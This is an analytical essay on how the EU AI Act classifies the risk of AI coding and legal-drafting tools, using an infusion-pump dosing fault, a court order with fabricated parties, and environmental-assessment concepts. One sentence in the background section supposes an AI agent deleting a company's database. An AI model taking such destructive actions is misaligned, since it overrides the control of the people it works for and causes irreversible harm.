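# Classifying the risk of AI systems whose harms flow through the artifacts they produce

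## Background: how a tool can cause harm through what it makes

Harm through artifacts occurs when a product, service or decision process fails because of something an AI tool made for it. An artifact is any work that lasts after the session with the tool ends, such as code, a design, a legal text or a report. The product, service or process that uses the artifact is its host system. Regulators sort AI systems into risk tiers largely by use, and a system's tier determines how much scrutiny it gets. Tools that write code or text for other people fit these tiers awkwardly because they have usually finished their work well before anyone is harmed, and someone else has decided what to do with the result.

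### The chain from tool to injury

The harm takes five steps to arrive:

1. A tool produces an artifact with a fault in it.
2. Someone reviews the artifact and misses the fault, or nobody reviews it.
3. The artifact enters a host system.
4. The host system fails, often much later and only under certain conditions.
5. A person suffers the consequences.

Anyone who catches a fault in an artifact before it causes harm can prevent that harm. *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*, a notice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes a real example. People with type 1 diabetes use the app, which includes a dose calculator, to control an insulin pump. When a user typed ".2" to ask for 0.2 units of insulin, the calculator dropped the decimal point and displayed 2 units; ".20" could become 20. The faulty versions went out between April and December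 2023. The recall covered 28,919 devices in the United States, and the company had reports of two injuries and no deaths. Typing "0.2" did not trigger the fault. A user who typed ".2" could still notice the wrong number on the calculator screen, and again on the confirmation screen, before the pump delivered ten times the intended dose. The FDA does not mention AI, and a programmer may well have introduced the fault. Once the faulty code was in the app, though, it could cause the same harm whether a person or an AI wrote it.

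An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks by itself, can also do harm by acting. If an agent deletes a company's database, the damage is complete once the command runs, with no artifact for anyone to review and no host system to fail later. An AI system that refuses a loan harms a particular person directly through its decision. In both cases, a regulator can tell roughly who is at risk by looking at the system's job. A regulator cannot do this for a general tool for writing code, because its output may end up in a video game or in a hospital.

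The boundary between producing an artifact and acting is somewhat blurry. A coding agent that writes a script and installs it on a live system without asking anyone does both. The clear cases differ in how many independent human decisions come between the tool's output and the harm. There are several for a medical device and none for the deleted database.

### Three examples

The first example is an infusion pump, a hospital device that feeds a drug into a patient at a controlled rate. An engineer at the manufacturer asks a general coding assistant, which its provider sells for programming of every kind, to write the routine that calculates the rate. For many drugs the calculation is

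rate (mL per hour) = dose (µg per kg per minute) × weight (kg) × 60 ÷ concentration (µg per mL).

With a dose of 5, a patient weight of 70 kg and a concentration of 1,600, the pump should run at about 13 mL an hour. Suppose the pump also accepts weights in pounds, but the assistant's routine does not convert them. The routine would treat the same patient's weight of 154 pounds as 154 kg and run the pump at about 29 mL an hour, delivering a little more than double the right dose. That rate does not look absurd on a screen, and a test suite that only uses kilograms would not catch the error.

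Device makers use such assistants. ZEISS, a German manufacturer of optical and medical equipment, has described adding the coding assistant GitHub Copilot to existing digital medical projects with large codebases. Black Duck, which sells software-testing tools, surveyed more than 750 developers for a 2025 report on embedded software, the kind that runs inside devices, and found that 89% of development teams use AI coding assistants. A quarter of the organisations forbid them, but three quarters of those, or nearly a fifth of all the organisations surveyed, admit that their developers use them anyway. If that last figure is even roughly right, some manufacturers do not know which parts of their code came from an AI tool, though Black Duck has a commercial interest in alarming figures.

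A software fix can also introduce a new fault. The manufacturer Fresenius Kabi had to correct the software of its Ivenix infusion pump after faults linked to interrupted therapy and two serious injuries. Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA Class I recall* reported that the remedy was an update to version 5.10.2. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction*, that version can make the pump report a false value for battery health and set off an alarm that shuts the pump down within five minutes unless someone plugs it in. By 30 April 2026 the company had reported no serious injuries from this second fault. Here too the FDA does not mention AI. The update was itself an artifact, and it went through the same steps as the code it replaced.

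In the second example, a drafting tool writes the reasoning of a judgment, and something very close to this has happened. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary order against a state law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. In a letter to the head of the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant", and that the court had then published an early draft that had skipped the usual reviews. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that an appeals court later found that the draft named eleven plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed four phrases to the statute that it does not contain, and relied on declarations from four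 people who appear nowhere in the record.

The state's lawyers pointed out the errors within two days, and the court replaced the order with a corrected one that still cited a nonexistent case. On 22 October 2026 the appeals court set aside a later injunction by Wingate in the same case and sent the case to another judge, without ruling on whether the law is constitutional. It also faulted Wingate's reading of Supreme Court precedent, so the fabrications were one ground among others. Wingate did not trace any particular error to Perplexity and said the root cause was "a lapse in human oversight", the second step of the chain. His chambers responded by adding human checks. A second clerk now reviews every draft independently, and staff attach a printed copy of every case it cites. This is a simple form of independent verification, a check that does not rely on the tool that made the artifact.

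The same tool could instead write a lawyer's brief in the same case. A judge would review the brief, and the other side would have every reason to attack it. This check worked in a New York case covered by Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A federal judge imposed case-terminating sanctions on an attorney whose filings contained false AI-generated citations, and ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem. The check is less reassuring if both sides rely on similar tools, as in a case described in Amir (2026), *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, where the judge removed the lawyers. A judgment doesn't go through such a check before it is issued. Senator Chuck Grassley, who asked Wingate for the explanation, argued in a statement from the Senate Judiciary Committee that judges should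 meet a higher standard than attorneys because their rulings bind the people before them.

In the third example, a coding assistant responds to requests for a login page with code that doesn't limit how many passwords a visitor can try. Thousands of developers accept it for sites such as a bakery's order form, a sports club's website and a clinic's booking page. A break-in at any one site does limited damage, but an attacker who has learned to recognise the code can try the same attack wherever it appears. This scale is plausible because the practice is common. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border and justice databases, cites a study of software engineers in which 85% of respondents used AI assistants to write new code.

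### Risk tiers in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's page on the EU AI Act outlines four tiers of risk. The top tier, unacceptable risk, consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring. The second, high risk, covers uses that can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, such as credit scoring that denies people a loan. According to the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system becomes high-risk either through EU product-safety law or through a list of sensitive uses. Providers, who develop high-risk systems and put them on the market, must assess the risks, document the system, log its activity and design it for human oversight. Deployers, who use the systems professionally, must exercise that oversight. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products.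 The third tier, which the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* labels "limited risk", requires disclosure, so that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. Most systems, such as spam filters, are in the lowest tier, for which the Act adds no rules. General-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and form the basis of many systems, have separate rules. The Commission's examples of high-risk uses include AI that prepares court rulings but not AI that writes software.

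### Environmental assessment and its kinds of effect

Environmental law has long dealt with actions that cause harm later and through other people's choices. Before deciding on a project, an authority screens it and, if its effects may be significant, assesses it in depth. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 governs this process, and the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) sets out the steps. An agency can exclude from study those categories of action that normally have no significant effect. It writes a short environmental assessment if significant effects are unlikely or their significance is unknown, and must prepare a full environmental impact statement if it expects significant effects. The law requires the agency to consider the effects but does not dictate its decision. European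 practice is broadly similar. *Guidelines for the Assessment of Indirect and Cumulative Impacts* (Walker and Johnston, 1999) advises assessors to settle the scope of the study, describe the baseline (what would happen without the project), judge the size and significance of the impacts, look for ways to reduce them, and report.

The best-known definitions of the different effects are in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Terminology and Index* (1978):

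- Direct effects "are caused by the action and occur at the same time and ...".
- Indirect effects are also "caused by the action" but are "later in time or farther removed in distance", and they count only if they are "still reasonably foreseeable".
- Cumulative impact is "the impact on the environment" that results from "the incremental impact of the action" when one adds it to "other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions". It makes no difference "what agency (Federal or non-Federal) or person undertakes such other actions".

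These definitions no longer have legal force. The Council removed all versions of its regulations from the federal code because it concluded that it may lack the authority to bind other agencies, and it made the removal final in January 2026. It did not base the removal on any defect in the definitions, which are still useful for sorting cases.

The deleted database and the refused loan are direct effects. The overdose in the pump example is indirect, because an engineer only receives some code when and where the tool is used. It is harder to say whether the overdose is reasonably foreseeable. The assistant's provider can foresee that some customers write medical software but not that this customer will build this pump, and courts have disagreed about when a later actor's own decision breaks the causal link. Walker and Johnston, who found no agreed definitions in the field, count as indirect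 any impact that is not a direct result of the project, often one that arises through "a complex pathway". Their definition doesn't require foreseeability, so the overdose would clearly qualify.

Wingate's order is a borderline case between direct and indirect harm because the draft entered the public record without review. The brief is a clearer case of indirect harm because it changes nobody's rights until a judge accepts it.

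A break-in at the bakery's site is also an indirect effect, and the thousands of break-ins together look like a cumulative one. The Council wrote that cumulative impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions", which describes the login example well. But the label depends on which action is being assessed. If it is one developer's choice to accept the routine, the other developers' choices are separate actions, and the total is cumulative. If it is the provider's release of the assistant, every break-in is an indirect effect of that release, and the whole total is attributed to the provider.

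The 1978 text lists "growth inducing effects" among the indirect effects, so induced effects are not a separate class. The standard example is a new road that brings new traffic. The counterpart for an AI system is software or text that nobody would have produced if it had not become so cheap to make, such as a dosing feature that the pump's manufacturer would otherwise have left out.

### The question of the tool's tier

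There are reasons for and against basing a tool's risk tier on what its output later becomes part of. Code that can double a drug dose in an infusion pump deserves more care than code that animates a game, and only the tool's provider can improve all such code at once. But the same coding assistant can write both. If use in one infusion pump were enough to make it high-risk, nearly every general tool for writing code or text would be high-risk too, because someone will eventually use its output in something dangerous. The tier would then no longer separate riskier tools from safer ones. The pump's manufacturer knows exactly what the code is for and is responsible for the finished device, but leaving the matter to the manufacturer is reasonable only to the extent that its checks catch the faults in AI-written code.

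## Intended purpose and safety components: coding tools under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the coding assistant that wrote the faulty dosing routine in the pump example is probably not a high-risk system. An AI system built into the same pump to calculate the dose would be high-risk, although a mistake by either could give the patient the same overdose. The Act treats them differently because of how it defines a safety component and how much weight it gives to intended purpose, the use for which the provider offers a system.

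### The amended Act and the draft guidelines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, revised the definition of a safety component. It also postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for products. Lawmakers said they did this partly because technical standards were late. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

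A model already on the EU market before the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the new rules until its design changes significantly. A pump with built-in AI that goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore be sold for years without meeting them, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, published on 19 May 2026, are the most detailed official interpretation of these rules. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. They also predate the amendment and quote the old definition of a safety component. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, does not list the adoption among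 the latest developments as of 24 November, so the Commission may still change the passages that matter most for coding tools.

### The pump under Article 6(1)

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, the system must be a product covered by one of the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or its provider must intend it as a safety component of such a product. Second, those laws must require the product to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale.

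The pump meets the second condition. Medical devices are on the Annex I list, and the EU's Medical Device Regulation puts powered devices that deliver medicines into classes that need an outside assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows official standards, but in the European Commission's view, taking this option does not move the AI system out of the high-risk tier. An assessment that the law requires only because of something like radio interference does not satisfy the condition.

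A general coding assistant can be high-risk under Article 6(1) only as a safety component, because it is not itself a regulated product. The Commission treats an AI system as a product in its own right if the provider markets it independently, it has its own intended purpose, and an Annex I law regulates it directly. A general coding assistant does not meet the third condition. The Annex I laws cover products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, not general programming tools, and the AI Act does not extend them to new products.

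Article 3(14) defines two kinds of safety component. The first fulfils a safety function, which means that it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. An example is an AI system that stops a pump when it detects air in the tube. The second has some other purpose, but its failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property".

The Commission illustrates the second route with a household gas appliance, such as a boiler, in which an AI system adjusts combustion to save energy. Although saving energy is not a safety function, the system is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a failure of the AI could cause a carbon monoxide leak, a fire or an explosion. An AI system that only learns when a household wants its heating on is not a safety component, because at worst it could leave the house cold or raise the heating bill.

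The amendment keeps this result. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, automation and quality control, but Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Like the combustion optimiser, an AI system inside the infusion pump that turned a prescription into a flow rate would be a safety component, and therefore high-risk, because a wrong rate could kill. This would be so even if the manufacturer offered it only to save nurses some arithmetic.

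### Why a coding tool seems to escape

For the assistant that writes the pump's code, the argument runs the other way:

1. A safety component must be part of the product.
2. The coding assistant stays outside the pump.
3. The code that goes into the pump is not itself an AI system.
4. So neither the assistant nor its code is a high-risk AI system under Article 6(1).

The argument depends mostly on the first premise. In paragraph 31 of the part of its draft on Annex I, the Commission describes a safety component as an AI system that is, or is intended to be, "part of a product". Without that requirement, the assistant would come close to qualifying. In paragraphs 38 and 39, the Commission counts incorrect outputs among the failures that matter and gives a programming error as one possible cause. It also considers how much influence an AI system has over a product's hazards, and an assistant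 that leaves out the conversion from pounds to kilograms has a great deal of influence. But the criteria in these paragraphs determine whether a component is a *safety* component, so they do not make something outside the product a component of it.

Article 6(1b) offers a possible way round this only if it is read literally and alone, which is hard to justify. In the European Union's amended text, it applies to "AI systems the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety", with no mention of a product, so its wording could cover an assistant whose faulty code doubles a dose. But Article 6(1b) is an exception to the exclusions in Article 6(1a), so it most naturally restores only systems that 6(1a) would remove. Article 6(1) still requires a safety component of a product. Lawmakers also explained the new definition as a way to stop the high-risk tier from spreading further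 than the risks justify, and a rule covering nearly every programming tool would fit poorly with that aim.

The second premise is true of the pump example but not of every arrangement. The Commission accepts that an AI system can be high-risk even if customers receive it separately from the product, for instance as an add-on or a remote service, so physical location is not decisive. If the manufacturer connected its pumps to an AI system on a remote server that wrote a new dosing script for each patient, the pumps would depend on that system during treatment. The system would then seem to be part of the product, even though it generates code. An assistant that an engineer used once, two years before the pump went on sale, is not part of the product.

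A harder case is an agent that the manufacturer leaves running to fix bugs and send updates to pumps already in hospitals. The Commission mentions software updates, but it is referring to AI systems delivered as updates rather than systems that write them.

The third premise depends on the Act's definition of an AI system, which the Commission quotes in the general part of its draft. Such a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The dosing routine is not an AI system because it only multiplies and divides its inputs by a fixed rule. The premise fails if the engineer uses the assistant to build a machine-learning model, such as one that predicts from pressure readings that a tube is about to block. The model in the pump would then be an AI system and probably a safety component, and the manufacturer would have to meet the high-risk requirements for it, but the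 assistant would still fall outside the high-risk category.

There is a reasonable case for treating the two kinds of AI so differently. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the amending regulation, list the risks that the high-risk requirements address, including unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and a lack of transparency. An AI system inside a pump exposes patients to those risks directly. A fixed routine always gives the same output for the same input, and an engineer can read it line by line and test it before any patient depends on it.

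The argument is weaker if nobody reads the code carefully, or if the tests miss the fault, as the kilogram-only tests do in the pump example. It also depends on checking, but whether or not anyone checks the code, Article 6(1) does not classify the assistant as high-risk.

### Tools sold for every purpose

The second route into the high-risk tier depends on the system's intended purpose and does not require a regulated product. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, such as employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and a system is generally high-risk if its provider intends it for one of these uses. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that have little influence on decisions. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents, so a provider could try to stay out of the tier by describing its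 tool vaguely.

In paragraph 12 of the general part, the Commission treats high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing encourage them.

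The Commission's rule goes somewhat beyond the ordinary meaning of "intended". A court might object that Article 3(12) refers to uses the provider has specified, not uses it has failed to rule out. But a provider that advertises a tool for everything has arguably specified every use, and without the rule, providers could reduce their obligations by marketing their tools vaguely.

Paragraph 12 may not apply to the assistant in the pump example, even though the assistant is a general tool. The paragraph can add a high-risk use to a tool's intended purposes only if that use is already in the Act, and the Commission describes the Annex III list as exhaustive. Writing software is not on that list. Selecting job applicants is, but an assistant that writes a program for selecting them does not itself select anyone.

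Clearer marketing would not change the outcome under Article 6(1) either. Even if a provider advertised its assistant specifically for infusion-pump code, the assistant would not be part of the pump. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas, and programming is not one of them.

Under paragraph 12, a general chatbot sold for any office task may count as high-risk because customers could use it to rank job applicants. A specialised coding assistant built on the same model would not, even if it wrote the same pump routine. Classifying the chatbot as high-risk would probably do little to make the pump safer, because a system's intended purpose also affects how the high-risk requirements apply to it. The provider would mainly have to address the risks of ranking applicants.

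EU lawmakers have been willing to regulate a tool by what it foreseeably produces when they could describe the harmful output. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned providers from marketing AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as systems whose providers lack adequate safeguards and for which such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".

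A similar rule for dangerous code would be much harder to write. An image of this kind violates the person it shows however it is used, but nobody can tell from the code alone whether the missing weight conversion is dangerous, because it is harmless in a program that only accepts kilograms.

### Critical infrastructure

The Annex III area closest to the pump example is critical infrastructure, because it also depends on whether the AI system is a safety component. It covers AI systems that providers intend as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppose an engineer at a water company uses the coding assistant to write a valve's control program, and a fault in the program bursts a water main.

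The Commission reads this entry more narrowly than Article 6(1). The AI system must itself directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and paragraph 181 of the Annex III part excludes systems that merely support, inform, organise or optimise. The entry also applies only to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical. The Commission gives the example of a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights, which is high-risk, unlike a platform that analyses the same traffic without directly triggering any change.

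This is close to the distinction in environmental assessment between direct and indirect effects. The coding assistant's effects are clearly indirect, because the valve program does nothing until the water company installs it. Writing the program is also development work, which is hard to describe as managing or operating the water supply.

The Commission applies the directness test inconsistently. It counts a real-time translation tool for transport staff as high-risk, although a translation affects safety only through what a driver or controller does after hearing it. It lists detecting worn parts as a safety function, yet excludes predictive-maintenance tools for roads and gas pipelines because other safeguards remain in place. More generally, it advises assessors to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm, so two similar tools can end up in different tiers because of the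 systems around them.

The Commission may have to revise this part because of Article 6(1b). Its insistence on a direct protective function in effect stops a system from qualifying as a safety component because of what happens if it fails. Article 6(1b) preserves that way to qualify, and the paragraph it qualifies applies to the whole Act. If the final guidelines follow the new wording, an AI system that runs the valve to save electricity could become high-risk. The assistant that wrote the valve's program still would not, because it would be a component of neither the waterworks nor the pump.

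Paragraphs 185 and 187 also exclude AI systems used solely for cybersecurity and components designed solely to prevent damage that third parties cause. If a water company's control system had the login page from the earlier example, with no limit on password attempts, an AI tool that scanned the page for that weakness would be excluded as a cybersecurity tool. It would be even harder to argue that the assistant that wrote the page has a protective function.

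For regulated products, the Commission takes the different view that a cybersecurity component can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people. An AI system that protects the login to a pump could therefore be high-risk while one that protects the login to a waterworks is not, even though an attacker could do physical damage through either.

### What suppliers owe under Article 25

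Article 25 divides responsibilities among the companies that contribute to a high-risk AI system. As the Commission explains, a company takes on the provider's duties if it changes an AI system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. This would happen if the pump's manufacturer put the assistant itself in charge of the flow rate. Under the European Union's amendment, the assistant's original provider would then have to hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

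Using the assistant to write code does not trigger this rule, because doing so does not make the assistant high-risk. Article 25(4) comes closer to covering the assistant, since it applies to third parties that supply an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components or processes "used or integrated in a high-risk AI system". The supplier and the provider of the high-risk system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amendment makes breaches of this duty subject to fines. Suppliers who release tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they release a general-purpose AI model.

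If the pump runs only ordinary code, Article 25(4) does not apply, because the pump contains no high-risk AI system. This is true even if an AI tool wrote all of the code.

If the pump contains the model that predicts blockages, and the engineer used the assistant to write its software, the answer depends on what "used in" means. On a narrow reading, a tool is used in a system only if the system relies on it while running, so the assistant does not count. A wider reading also covers tools used to build the system. The wording gives this reading some support, because "used" must add something to "integrated", and a process is more naturally a way of making a system than a part of one. Recital 88 of the original Act also mentions model training and testing among the purposes of such supplies. But the wider reading would seem to require a written agreement for every text editor and compiler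 the manufacturer buys. In May 2026 the Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the point.

Even on the wider reading, Article 25(4) would give the manufacturer information and help, but it would not require the supplier to test its tool on dosing code or reduce its error rate. A manufacturer also cannot sign an agreement about a tool it does not know its engineers are using. If developers ignore bans on AI assistants as often as Black Duck's survey suggests, some high-risk systems will contain code from assistants whose suppliers have no agreement with the manufacturer.

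### Whether product law is enough

A defender of the Act could argue that it need not cover the assistant because product law already covers the pump. The manufacturer must show that the whole device is safe, regardless of who or what wrote its software. The Medical Device Regulation requires the manufacturer to develop that software according to the state of the art, with risk management, verification and validation, and an outside body reviews the evidence. If the assistant were also classified as high-risk, its provider and the pump manufacturer would both be responsible for the same routine, even though the provider would know nothing about the pump.

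EU lawmakers are also moving towards relying on product law. The EU's amendment leaves AI in machinery largely to the Machinery Regulation. It also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where other product laws already give equivalent protection, so that those laws can replace duties under the AI Act.

For the pump, this is a strong answer as long as the manufacturer's checks work, but an outside body that reviews the test results may not notice that every test used kilograms. Lawmakers also have not treated product law as sufficient for AI inside products. In the amendment's recitals, they describe the Act's requirements as a complement to it, needed because AI brings its own risks. Some of those risks, such as unpredictable behaviour, also arise when the assistant writes the pump's code, but the complementary requirements do not apply to the assistant.

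The answer is much less convincing for software outside regulated products. The bakery's order form does not fall under any law in Annex I, and no outside body examines it before it goes online. The provider of the general-purpose model behind the assistant may have separate duties under the Act, but these do not depend on where the assistant's code is used. Even for device makers, product law applies to each product separately. A manufacturer that discovers the missing conversion has to correct its own pump, but another manufacturer that makes the same request to the same assistant may get the same fault.

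## Material influence on a decision: drafting tools under the EU AI Act

A tool that drafts judgments for a judge is high-risk under the EU AI Act, while a tool that drafts briefs for the lawyers in the same case is not. Neither tool is part of a regulated product, so their risk tier depends on Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. Point 8(a) covers AI systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a particular case. Annex III joins these two tasks with "and", but the European Commission treats help with either task as enough in its draft guidelines of May 2026.

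### Human review and the four exemptions

Under paragraph 70 of the draft, a system whose intended purpose includes a listed use falls under Annex III whether or not a person reviews its output. The Commission reasons that review does not change the system's purpose. High-risk systems must also have human oversight, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk tier by promising it. After the faulty order in Mississippi, Judge Wingate's chambers had a second clerk review every draft. A court in the EU could prevent many errors with the same check, but its drafting tool would still be high-risk.

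Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if its provider intends it for one of four kinds of task:

- A narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type or finding duplicates.
- Improving the result of finished human work, such as the style of a text that someone has already written.
- Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. The system must not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
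- Preparing for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files.

The exemptions do not apply if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability, work performance or likely behaviour. They also do not apply to AI in regulated products, so the provider of an AI dose calculator in an infusion pump could not use them.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasoning before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule them and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

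### What counts as material influence

All four exemptions rest on the idea that some systems hardly affect the decision. Under the amended Article 6(3), as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The explanatory text in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition* defines a system without material influence as one that does not affect the substance, and so the outcome, of a decision. A system can therefore have material influence even if a person makes the final decision.

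The Commission looks mainly at the task's role in the process and how close it is to the final human decision. A system that gives a benefits officer a list of the relevant legal provisions performs only a preparatory task, whereas one that evaluates the claim materially influences the decision, even if the officer is free to disagree.

This definition concerns whether a system affects a decision, not how much damage a wrong decision would do. In paragraph 88, the Commission allows no assessment of risk beyond the four conditions, so the recital's mention of systems that do not harm the protected interests "substantially" does not create a separate exemption for low-stakes uses. A tool that drafts decisions in small claims is high-risk even though little money is at stake. A tool that meets one of the conditions can be exempt even if some risk remains.

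### The court examples

The Commission classifies these tools for use in court cases:

| Tool | User | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts judgments, including the reasoning | Judge | High-risk |
| Selects precedents by analysing the facts of a case | Judge | High-risk |
| Drafts court filings | A party's lawyer | Not on the list |
| Transcribes hearings | Court | Not on the list |
| Builds a timeline from the evidence without evaluating it | Court | Not on the list |
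| Proofreads a judgment that a judge has written | Judge | Exempt |
| Checks a judge's finished draft for factual points it leaves out | Judge | Exempt |

A tool for drafting judgments and a tool for drafting filings could run on the same model and write the same paragraph. The Act puts them in different tiers because the lawyers who use the filing tool act for their clients and not on behalf of the court. This partly matches a difference in likely harm, because a brief binds nobody and the other side has a reason to attack it.

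But some filings go unopposed. For example, courts issue orders for payment when nobody disputes a debt, and the Commission classifies tools that draft these orders as high-risk. If a creditor's drafting tool puts the wrong sum in the claim and the debtor never responds, the judge may order payment of a sum that nobody has checked. Yet the creditor's tool is not high-risk, even though it made the mistake.

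The same rule applies to expert reports. An engineer appointed by the court to explain why a bridge collapsed may be acting on the court's behalf, so a tool for writing the engineer's report can be high-risk. The tool is not high-risk if its provider intends it only for experts hired by the parties. Similarly, a recruitment tool that scores CVs for an employer is high-risk, but one that helps a candidate tailor a CV to the job is not.

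The court uses both transcription and drafting tools, so the user's position cannot explain why the Commission treats them differently. The Commission instead relies on the task, since a transcription system records what people say without analysing it. The Commission accepts that a transcript may become part of the evidence and that errors in it may affect fundamental rights. If the system drops the "not" from "I did not sign the contract", the judge could reach the wrong result just as easily as if a drafting tool had made the mistake. Someone can check the transcript against the recording, but only if the court has kept the recording and somebody suspects an error.

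Proofreading comes after the judge has decided the case and written the reasons, so a tool that only improves the style should do little harm. The Commission requires that such improvements leave people's rights and their legal and economic position unchanged. A proofreading tool could still replace "may" with "must" in an order and create an obligation the judge never intended. One such mistake would not make the tool high-risk, because the exemption depends on the task its provider intends it to perform.

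The size of the possible harm matters when the Commission considers adding uses to Annex III. The criteria in Article 7(2), in Osborne Clarke's text, include how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, and whether they could opt out of the result or have it reversed. Once a use is on the list, the tier depends on the tool's task and user, so the size of the possible harm does not directly settle any of these cases.

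The tool that checks a finished draft for missing facts is on the list but exempt, so its provider has to document its assessment and register the tool. The provider of the transcription tool has to do neither, because that tool is not on the list. This is odd, because an error in a transcript could do more harm than failing to flag a missing fact to a judge who has already read the file.

### Transcript, summary and draft as one system

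Paragraph 75 of the draft prevents a provider from avoiding the high-risk tier by splitting a drafting tool into parts that each look harmless. If several AI systems form part of a larger one and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission assesses them as a single system. A part that would be exempt by itself then loses its exemption. Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function can remain exempt if it is genuinely separable and does not feed outputs that materially influence an individual case.

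The Commission applies the rule to a tool for courts that handle many similar cases. The tool extracts the facts from each claim, finds earlier decisions on similar facts, and suggests text for the new decision. If the tool only extracted facts, it could be exempt because that is a preparatory task, but the three functions together make it high-risk.

The rule could also apply when one tool transcribes a hearing, a second summarises the arguments and a third drafts the judgment. It clearly applies if one company sells all three as a single product. The law firm Gowling WLG reads the draft as requiring an end-to-end assessment whenever several AI agents work together, so replacing the three tools with agents would make no difference.

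The answer is less clear if a court buys the tools from three companies and links them itself. The transcript feeds directly into the summary and the draft, so under paragraph 76 transcription would probably no longer be treated separately. However, the transcription company intended its product only to produce transcripts. The court may have to take on the provider's duties if linking the tools gave one of them a new high-risk purpose. The transcription product would still not be high-risk for the company's other customers.

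In a third version, a clerk copies the transcript into the summarising tool and pastes the summary into the drafting tool. Nobody has configured the tools to work together, so the joint-output rule probably does not apply. The drafting tool is high-risk anyway, and so is a summarising tool that selects the key arguments for a judge, but the transcription tool is not. A missing "not" would reach the judgment by the same route in all three versions. The rule prevents providers from using system design to evade the high-risk tier, but it does not cover every tool whose output people copy into a high-risk system.

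### Police reports

Suppose a police force uses a tool that turns an officer's body-camera recording into a written report. Annex III lists five law enforcement uses: assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim, detecting lies, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing someone's risk of offending, and profiling. Writing reports is not among them, and the Commission gives no example of a report-writing tool. The closest entry is the one on evidence, but paragraph 365 excludes transcribing, translating and structuring information, and reconstructing timelines.

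A tool that only turns the recording into a narrative is therefore probably not high-risk. It would be high-risk if its provider also intended it to judge which of two witnesses was more credible, or how likely the suspect was to reoffend.

But writing a narrative usually involves some interpretation. If the recording shows a man moving his hand towards his waist, a report that he "reached for a weapon" resolves an ambiguity in a way that could lead to a charge. In the chapter on courts, the Commission considers an AI system likely to be high-risk if it assigns meaning to its sources or resolves an ambiguity in them. The law-enforcement list has no equivalent entry. A judge's tool that interpreted the recording this way would probably be high-risk, while the police tool would not, even if the judge later relied on the police report.

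Prosecutors are harder to classify. The Commission generally counts them as law enforcement, but they may also count as judicial authorities, depending on how independent they are under the applicable law and what the tool is for. A tool that drafts a prosecutor's legal reasoning could be high-risk in one member state but not in another where ministers can instruct prosecutors. That difference is hard to reconcile with paragraph 67, under which classification has a uniform effect throughout the EU.

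### Legislation

A tool that drafts legislation is not high-risk under the current list. The entry for judicial authorities does not cover parliaments, because they do not decide individual cases, and the only other entry in the same area concerns influencing elections and referendums.

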